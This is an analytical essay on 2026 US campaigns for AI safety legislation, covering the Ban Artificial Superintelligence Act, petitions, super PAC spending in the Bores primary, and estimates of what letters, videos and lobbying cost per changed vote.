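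The moratorium's opponents needed four Republicans to block it. Supporters of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act have to get their bill through a House committee, the full House, and a Senate in which most bills need 60 votes, and then past a president who opposes it.

Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar announced the "forthcoming" bill on 3 September 2026, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders). *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (Axios, 2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. Sanders introduced the Senate bill on 23 September, and Casar introduced the House version the next day.

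The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of other advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Companies would then need the department's approval to deploy such systems. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the pause would cover systems trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations, and that people who recklessly broke certain provisions could face 20 years in prison. Sanders and Casar's summary in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* also lists a "corporate death penalty".

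Campaigners asked the public to support the bill before it existed. A petition on Resistbot, a service that lets people send letters to officials by text message, dates from 10 September and describes the bill as already introduced. Food & Water Watch drafted its message to Congress in the same period. That draft describes a ban on systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance, while The Standard describes the House bill as covering AI that surpasses human abilities in most fields. People who sent the draft were supporting a broader ban, because a system could match people at many tasks long before it surpassed them at most.

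The petitions with public counts drew few signatures. Resistbot's *Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* had 271 in mid-September, with a goal of 500. Amendment's *Pass the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which is addressed to candidates for office, had 833 in mid-October and was gaining about 40 a week. If nobody signed both, that is about 1,100 people, or two to three per House district. Food & Water Watch very likely reached more people because it has many members, but its pages don't show how many messages were sent. Its petition runs on a page with the logo of Daily Kos, a liberal news site, so most of its signers probably live in districts whose representatives already lean towards regulation.

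These petitions can't have caused the bill, because they came after it was announced. Earlier campaigns may have helped. ControlAI's staff had been briefing congressional offices for months, and the Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement had already called for a prohibition. But Sanders had his own reasons. He had been calling for limits on AI since the previous year, including a halt to data centre construction, and senior people at AI companies had begun to warn publicly about what they were building. Common Dreams reports that warnings in the preceding weeks from Jacob Coxon, an AI researcher, and other insiders had heightened concern. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that several current employees of AI companies endorsed the bill.

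The petitions could affect how many other members sponsor the bill. Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, was among the original co-sponsors in the House. Congress records the date each later co-sponsor joins, so anyone can check whether the list grew and whether the new co-sponsors represent the districts that sent the most messages. A correlation wouldn't show that the messages caused members to join, because progressive districts have more petition signers and also more representatives who would sponsor the bill unprompted.

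The bill also divided groups that agree on the danger. According to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the head of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously, but wanted "a more measured approach". The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that favours faster adoption of technology, responded on the day of the announcement, calling the ban a profound mistake that would delay medical and economic benefits (ITIF, 2026). The ally's hesitation is more of a problem than the think tank's predictable opposition, because an undecided legislator can cite it as a respectable reason not to sign.

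By early November neither version had become law. The House bill was with the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, and the Senate bill was with the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. Both will expire when the Congress ends in January 2027, and the bill numbers in Food & Water Watch's petition will then be out of date.

The bill's prospects improved on 3 November, when Democrats won both chambers. Casar and Sanders had said that the ban should be a top priority if that happened, and on 4 November Ansari called for putting a pause and a ban at the top of the agenda "on day 1". But the election is weak evidence of public demand for the ban. Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep* reports that voters also rejected AI data centres in local ballots, but that much of the opposition to data centres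 comes from electricity bills and noise. Trump is still the main obstacle to the bill. He told the United Nations in September that his government would encourage superintelligence and not rein it in, and overriding his veto would take two-thirds of both chambers.

So a message in support of the ban is unlikely to help it pass before 2029. It might help persuade Democratic leaders to hold hearings on the bill or a presidential candidate to adopt it, which are easier to achieve. Campaigns will have a good opportunity to test whether their messages have even this much effect when the sponsors reintroduce the bill, because every member of Congress will then have to decide again whether to co-sponsor it. Food & Water Watch could email its supporters in a random half of the districts in the first month, compare the number of co-sponsors from each half, and then email the rest in the second month.

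### Money for Alex Bores

Campaigns can also try to elect new legislators when they can't persuade the current ones. In 2026 AI safety supporters asked people to give money and time to Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member running for the US House in the 12th district, in Manhattan. He was the lead sponsor of the RAISE Act, New York's AI transparency law, and he wanted mandatory reporting and independent safety tests for the most advanced models. He lost the Democratic primary on 23 June to fellow assemblyman Micah Lasher, as CBS News' *Assemblyman Micah Lasher wins crowded Democratic House primary in NY-12* (2026) projected.

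Most of the money came through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on an election as long as they don't coordinate with a candidate. Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics* gives these figures:

| Who paid | Amount | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs and Democracy PAC, part of a network with indirect funding from Anthropic | over $13 million | Elect Bores |
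| You Can Push Back, funded by the crypto executive Chris Larsen | $3.3 million | Elect Bores |
| DREAM NYC, backed by AI workers and people linked to AI safety | $2.5 million | Elect Bores |
| Employees of AI companies, directly to his campaign | over $450,000 | Elect Bores |
| Leading the Future, funded by the investors a16z, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others | over $8 million | Defeat Bores |
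| Michael Bloomberg, former mayor of New York | at least $10 million | Elect Lasher |

Outside money on the two sides was nearly equal. Pro-safety committees spent a little over $19 million, while the money working against Bores, from Leading the Future and Bloomberg, came to at least $18 million. The usual summary, that pro-safety committees outspent the industry's by more than two to one and still lost, leaves out Bloomberg's money, which worked against Bores whatever Bloomberg thought about AI. The narrow defeat therefore isn't strong evidence that the spending for Bores was useless.

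Direct gifts are the part of the money supporting Bores that a call to action could plausibly produce. The $450,000 from employees of AI companies is about 2% of what the super PACs spent for him, and excludes gifts from other people. The law limited each person to $3,500 per election, so even if everyone gave the maximum for both the primary and the general election, that sum required at least 65 donors, and there were probably many more. A dollar given directly is also worth more to a candidate than a dollar spent by a super PAC, because candidates are entitled to television stations' lowest advertising rates shortly before an election and can decide what their ads say. Even so, if the appeals raised a few hundred thousand dollars, the effect would be hard to detect in a race where AI-related committees spent $27 million.

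Bores lost to Lasher by about four or five points. Transformer reported a result of 39% to 35% with 87% of the votes counted, and Our Town Downtown's *Bores in Defeat Says A.I is “the Fight of Our Time”* reported 39.1% to 34%. Lasher began with large advantages unrelated to AI. He had worked for Jerry Nadler, the retiring congressman, and both Nadler and the governor had endorsed him.

Betting odds offer a rough baseline. When Leading the Future entered the race in November 2025, the prediction market Kalshi gave Bores a 10% chance of winning and Lasher 61%. The day before the vote, Bores was at 31% and Lasher at 68%. Because Lasher's odds also rose, Bores's 21-point gain came from the other candidates' decline. An independent poll in April had Bores nine points behind, and by May the polls had the two within four points of each other. Something helped him, possibly the donations and advertisements,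 or possibly the free press coverage that followed when AI investors singled him out for attack.

If the second possibility is right, Leading the Future may have made Bores famous by spending $8 million against him, and the safety committees may have hurt him by spending $19 million in his favour. Leading the Future's advertisements attacked him for the support he got from rival committees. Lasher used this in his victory speech, promising not to take his cues from either of the "two big AI companies" that had taken an interest in the race. Small donations from many people wouldn't leave a candidate open to the same charge, which is a reason to ask the public to give even when a few rich donors could supply more.

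It also isn't clear how much a victory for Bores would have achieved. Lasher supported a national moratorium on building data centres and limits on the government's use of AI, and the two might have voted the same way on most AI bills. If so, donors were paying to elect a specialist who would write such bills rather than an ally who would vote for them. That could still be worth a lot in a chamber where few members understand the subject.

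Leading the Future aimed to influence more than one seat. Transformer compares its strategy with that of Fairshake, a super PAC funded by the crypto industry, which spent more than $40 million in 2024 to defeat Senator Sherrod Brown and deterred other politicians from opposing it. If the attack on Bores had the same effect, legislators elsewhere should have become more reluctant to sponsor AI safety laws after June. Early signs suggest otherwise. By September, possible 2028 presidential candidates were hurrying to publish plans for regulating AI. But they may be harder to frighten than state legislators, so a better test is whether state legislators introduce fewer AI bills in 2027 than in 2026, particularly in places where Leading the Future has spent money.

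To measure the effect of its appeal, a group could send it to a random half of its mailing list and wait a week before sending it to the other half. Federal records list the name and employer of anyone who gives a candidate more than $200 in total, along with the dates of their gifts, so the group could match larger gifts to its list instead of relying on donors' memories. If the people who got the appeal first had given no more than the rest by election day, the appeal affected only the timing of their gifts. The group could also use the records to check whether these people gave less to other candidates who support AI safety laws, since Bores was not the only one asking them for money.

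## Estimates of what it costs to change a vote

A supporter who gave Alex Bores $3,500 could instead have paid for a campaign to persuade sitting legislators. Choosing between them requires some idea of what it costs to change a vote. Michael Dickens estimated this in *Writing Your Representatives*, starting from the New Hampshire and Michigan trials, in which messages from constituents changed how legislators voted.

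### From one message to one result

The model has five steps:

1. Take the change in votes per message from the two trials. Dickens uses smaller changes than the trials found, to be conservative.
2. Use the number of legislators to work out how far one message shifts the total vote.
3. Multiply by the chance that a shift of that size changes the result. This chance comes from voting records in Congress, which show what proportion of results would have flipped if a given percentage of votes had changed.
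4. For Congress, increase the number of messages in line with the difference in population between a medium-sized state and the whole country.
5. Double that number, because Congress gets more attention than a state legislature and probably more messages per person.

Step 2 of the post's outline multiplies by the number of legislators. For a message to one legislator, it should divide, because one vote is a smaller share of a larger chamber. With realistic inputs, multiplying would mean that one message changes more than one result, so the mistake is probably in the description and not in the model.

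A simpler version gives nearly the same answer:

$$N = \frac{1}{e \times q}$$

The number of messages needed per changed result is $N = 1/(eq)$, where $e$ is the increase in one legislator's probability of support per message and $q$ is the probability that one more vote changes the result. In Michigan, the target averaged about 40 calls per legislator, and support rose by about 12 percentage points, or 0.3 points per call. At that rate, gaining one vote takes 333 calls on average. With an invented value of 2% for $q$, changing a result takes about 16,700 calls.

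Dickens estimates 17,000, though he probably used different inputs. In his table of the trials, he lists the 12 points with 22 calls, the lowest of the three targets, which would make each call nearly twice as effective.

| Legislature | Messages per changed result (median) | Cost (median) | Cost (mean) | 90% range for cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 17,000 | $440,000 | $130,000 | $31,000 to $3.8 million |
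| California | not stated | $3.1 million | $930,000 | $220,000 to $27 million |
| Congress | 2.2 million | $58 million | $17 million | $4 million to $500 million |

The costs are the value of volunteers' time, so a campaign wouldn't pay the $58 million. Dividing one median by the other gives about $26 per message, which is high because Dickens assumes that volunteers write their own letters and earn more than most people.

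### Checking the figure for Congress

Dickens also writes that 19,000 messages would have a 1% chance of changing a result in Congress. That implies 1.9 million messages per changed result, while his summary gives 2.2 million. The figures differ because the example uses his mean and the summary uses his median.

The scaling is harder to reproduce. The United States has about 34 times as many people as Michigan, and doubling that gives 68, so Michigan's 17,000 messages should become about 1.2 million. That is a little over half the published figure. California has a similar gap, since its figure is seven times Michigan's but it has only four times as many people. Both results would make sense if the model scaled up from a state of about 5.5 million people, roughly midway between New Hampshire and Michigan. This is a guess, but it would explain why Michigan's figure looks low compared with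 the other two.

Whether population is the right basis for scaling matters more than a factor of two. Congress has 3.6 times as many members as Michigan's legislature, and each member represents about nine times as many people. Adjusting for the number of members is reasonable, because one vote is less likely to be decisive in a larger body. The rest of the adjustment assumes that a legislator with nine times as many constituents needs nine times as many messages. If members respond to the number of messages rather than the share of constituents who write, a campaign would need only about 120,000 messages per result in Congress.

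Dickens supports scaling by population by noting that Michigan has seven times New Hampshire's population and that its trial used about seven times as many messages per legislator. But the campaigns chose those numbers, so the match isn't evidence of how many messages legislators needed. The comparison also uses state populations instead of the number of people each legislator represents, which is more than 25 times as high for a Michigan House member as for one in New Hampshire. Counts of the mail that state offices receive would be more useful than population, but Dickens found none.

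### Two ways to average

The means in the table are lower than the medians because of how Dickens calculates them. Suppose changing a result is equally likely to take 10,000 messages or a million. The mean number of messages per result is 505,000. But a campaign that sends 1,000 messages has a 10% chance of success in the first case and a 0.1% chance in the second, or about 5% overall, which is the same chance it would have if every result took about 19,800 messages.

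The second calculation averages results per message, then inverts the answer. This is the right average for a funder who wants the most results for the money, because a campaign that turns out to be nearly hopeless can at worst achieve nothing. Averaging messages per result would let that case dominate the average, because each result would take a huge number of messages.

Dickens accepts this reasoning but emphasises the medians, because it seems perverse for greater uncertainty to make a campaign look more attractive. He admits that using the median is probably the wrong fix. Lowering the estimated effect on votes directly would be better, since the most optimistic cases rest on two small trials that probably overstate that effect.

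### One assumption at a time

The next table starts from the simpler Michigan calculation and changes one assumption in each row. It counts the sender's time as $26 per personal message.

| Change | Messages per changed result | Value of senders' time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16,700 | $430,000 |
| Effect on votes is a quarter as large | 66,700 | $1.7 million |
| No gain after 20 messages, and the campaign stops there | 8,300 | $220,000 |
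| No gain after 20 messages, but the campaign sends 115 to each legislator | 48,000 | $1.2 million |
| Form messages, each worth a quarter of a personal one | 66,700 | $170,000 |
| An opponent wins back half the votes gained | 33,300 | $870,000 |
| An opponent wins back nine-tenths of the votes gained | 167,000 | $4.3 million |

The smaller effect, 3 points instead of 12, is quite plausible for AI. Bergan (2015), in *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote*, expected calls to matter less on publicised and polarising issues, and the doubling for Congress only roughly allows for this.

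If only the first 20 messages to a legislator have any effect, a campaign can save money by stopping there. If the first 20 calls produced the whole 12-point gain in Michigan, each had twice the effect of the average call, and a campaign that stopped at 20 would get the same result at half the cost. Sending 115 messages to each legislator would waste more than four-fifths of them.

A form message seems to have less effect than a personal letter, but Dickens thinks it takes about a tenth as long to send. Forms therefore achieve more per hour as long as each has more than a tenth of a letter's effect. He also suspects that most of the emails in the New Hampshire trial were forms. If so, the trial's estimate already reflects the effect of forms and doesn't need to be reduced to account for them.

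A message can be just as valuable when an opponent would have lobbied anyway. The cost rises if the opponent responds by winning votes back, or has already made the bill so unpopular that one more vote would rarely change the outcome. The Michigan trial offers little evidence on this because, as *Call Your Legislator* notes, there was little other campaigning on the bill.

AI regulation has much stronger opponents. *What AI companies want* reports that Leading the Future had raised $125 million by the end of 2025, though Public First Action, which supports regulation, had raised $80 million by the end of June 2026. Opponents' lobbying may also be more effective per dollar. emLab's *The social cost of political lobbying around climate policy* found that firms that expected to lose from the Waxman–Markey climate bill lobbied more effectively than firms that expected to gain. The combined lobbying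 of both sides reduced the bill's chance of becoming law by an estimated 13 percentage points.

The estimate for a state campaign therefore depends most on the opponent, because nothing limits the share of votes it might win back. The size of the effect on votes matters second most. For Congress, scaling by population instead of only by the number of members changes the estimate about ninefold, nearly as much as the strongest opponent in the table does.

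A campaign can't control most of these things, but it can choose which vote to target. If one more vote has a 10% rather than a 2% chance of deciding the result, the starting figure falls to 3,300 messages. But no number of messages to one senator could have changed a result like the 99–1 vote on state AI laws.

### Why a bigger campaign can't simply buy a result

Dickens warns that the model applies only to campaigns of normal size. If 19,000 messages have a 1% chance of changing a result, 1.9 million messages would not make that change certain. Even 100 separate campaigns, each with an independent 1% chance, would have only a 63% chance of changing at least one result.

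One enormous campaign would probably do worse than many modest ones. Spread evenly, 1.9 million messages would be about 3,600 for each member of Congress, and offices would soon recognise them as an organised drive. If only the first 20 messages count, a Michigan campaign can gain at most about 18 votes, however many more messages it sends. If each vote has a 2% chance of being decisive, 18 votes give a 36% chance of changing the result. The cost of a changed result is therefore best understood as an average over many modest campaigns on different bills.

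Changing a vote also doesn't guarantee a law. Dickens thinks he would pay $58 million to pass a federal version of the RAISE Act or SB 53, a similar California law. But a bill that wins one close vote still needs approval from the other chamber and the president. If only half of the changed votes led to laws, a law would cost $116 million.

### What it costs to produce a message

The model starts with people who are already writing. A group that uses videos to find them also has to pay for the videos, so the full cost is

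$$C = N \times \left(\frac{v}{m} + t\right)$$

where $v$ is the cost of one view, $m$ is the number of extra messages per view and $t$ is the value of the sender's time per message.

Mox estimates that AI safety videos get about 120 viewer-minutes per dollar. If the average viewer watches for five minutes, an invented figure, a dollar buys 24 views at about 4 cents each. The cost of a message depends on how many viewers respond. The first two response rates below come from the videos compared in *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos*, and the third is invented. The results use Dickens's median numbers of messages and leave out the senders' time.

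| Emails per 100 views | Cost per email | Cost per changed result, Michigan | Cost per changed result, Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 (Siliconversations) | $1.67 | $28,000 | $3.7 million |
| 0.14 (the most Rational Animations is likely to have achieved) | $30 | $510,000 | $65 million |
| 0.01 (invented) | $417 | $7.1 million | $920 million |

If each email has a quarter of the effect of a personal message, each changed result costs four times as much. Even without that adjustment, the cost estimates vary 250-fold, so a campaign that doesn't know its response rate has little idea what a changed result costs.

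The Michigan column also understates the cost for an ordinary YouTube video, because only about 3% of American viewers live in Michigan. If emails from other states did not help the campaign, the $28,000 would become nearly $1 million. Advertising only in Michigan might be cheaper. Abramovitch and Chen estimate that paid promotion yields about 8 viewer-minutes per dollar, a fifteenth of the return Mox cites. At that rate, the cost would be about $420,000 if people who saw the advertisements responded equally well.

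These are the costs of a whole campaign. If a group is making the video anyway, adding a request costs almost nothing, though it drives away some viewers. At the lowest response rate, funding a video only to generate messages would be a poor use of money, but adding a request to a video the group has already funded to inform people could still be worthwhile.

### Spending the money on lobbyists

In *Lobbying can have a small effect on policy enactment but very valuable returns*, Kang (2015) estimated the effect of professional lobbying on 538 energy policies that Congress considered in 2007 and 2008. She found that a group would have to spend at least $3 million to change a policy's chance of becoming law by 1.2 percentage points, even if nobody else lobbied. At that rate, each law would cost at least $250 million, though spending that much would not guarantee one.

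Neither letters nor lobbying is clearly cheaper. The $58 million estimate for letters is lower than Kang's figure for lobbying, but it is the cost of changing a vote, which may not lead to a law. The two methods cost the same per law if about 23% of changed votes lead to laws, and lobbying is cheaper if fewer do. The $58 million also leaves out the cost of recruiting the letter writers. Kang's figure comes from a model of observed lobbying, while letters have experimental support only in state legislatures.

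The Center for AI Policy, a small non-profit, reported about $484,000 of in-house lobbying after late 2023, according to Legis1. The total is approximate because Legis1 lists a larger sum for one of the group's lobbyists than for the whole organisation. At Kang's rate, that money would raise one policy's chance of becoming law by at most 0.2 percentage points. On Dickens's median estimate, letters worth the same amount would have about a 0.8% chance of changing one vote in Congress.

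Even such small chances can justify the money. The energy policies Kang studied were worth over $400 billion to major oil companies, which spent $160 million on lobbying. AI companies may be making a similar calculation. Anthropic spent $1.6 million on federal lobbying in the first quarter of 2026, up from $360,000 a year earlier, and Meta spent $7.1 million, according to Axios (2026). In 2025, Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* counted 3,570 lobbyists working on AI issues, nearly seven for each member of Congress, though some represented non-profits. A safety group probably can't match this lobbying. But Cohen and Struthers studied climate bills in California in *Can Low-Cost Advocacy Tactics Advance Legislation?* and concluded that groups with few resources can be effective even when others lobby.

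Other research also finds that lobbying has little effect on votes. *Lobbying and Democracy* (2025) estimates modest effects on votes in Congress, and the briefings that Camp and colleagues tested had no detectable effect. Even if in-person briefings had the largest effect in their range, a gain of 2.9 percentage points, a lobbyist discussing one bill would need about 34 meetings to gain one co-sponsor. However, Dickens points out that the lobbyists in those trials contacted legislators only once or twice about an issue, while conventional wisdom holds that lobbying works mainly through long-term relationships. Kang adds that an estimate based on introduced bills would miss any effect lobbying has on which policies Congress considers.

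ControlAI's British campaign allows a fairer comparison, because its briefings and its supporters' emails both aimed at signatures on the same statement. About three staff collected 125 signatures in 16 months. If each staff member cost $100,000 a year, an invented figure, a signature cost about $3,200. lgonza estimates that emails produced one signature per 1,000 to 2,000 sent. At $1.67 to $30 an email, a signature cost between $1,700 and $60,000, so emails match briefings on cost only when a video gets an unusually good response. However, lgonza's estimate probably leaves out briefings that emails helped to arrange.

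ControlAI has also briefed more than 100 members of Congress and staff since mid-2025. Comparing the cost of those briefings with the number of briefed members who later co-sponsor a bill would be more useful to an American funder than the British figures.
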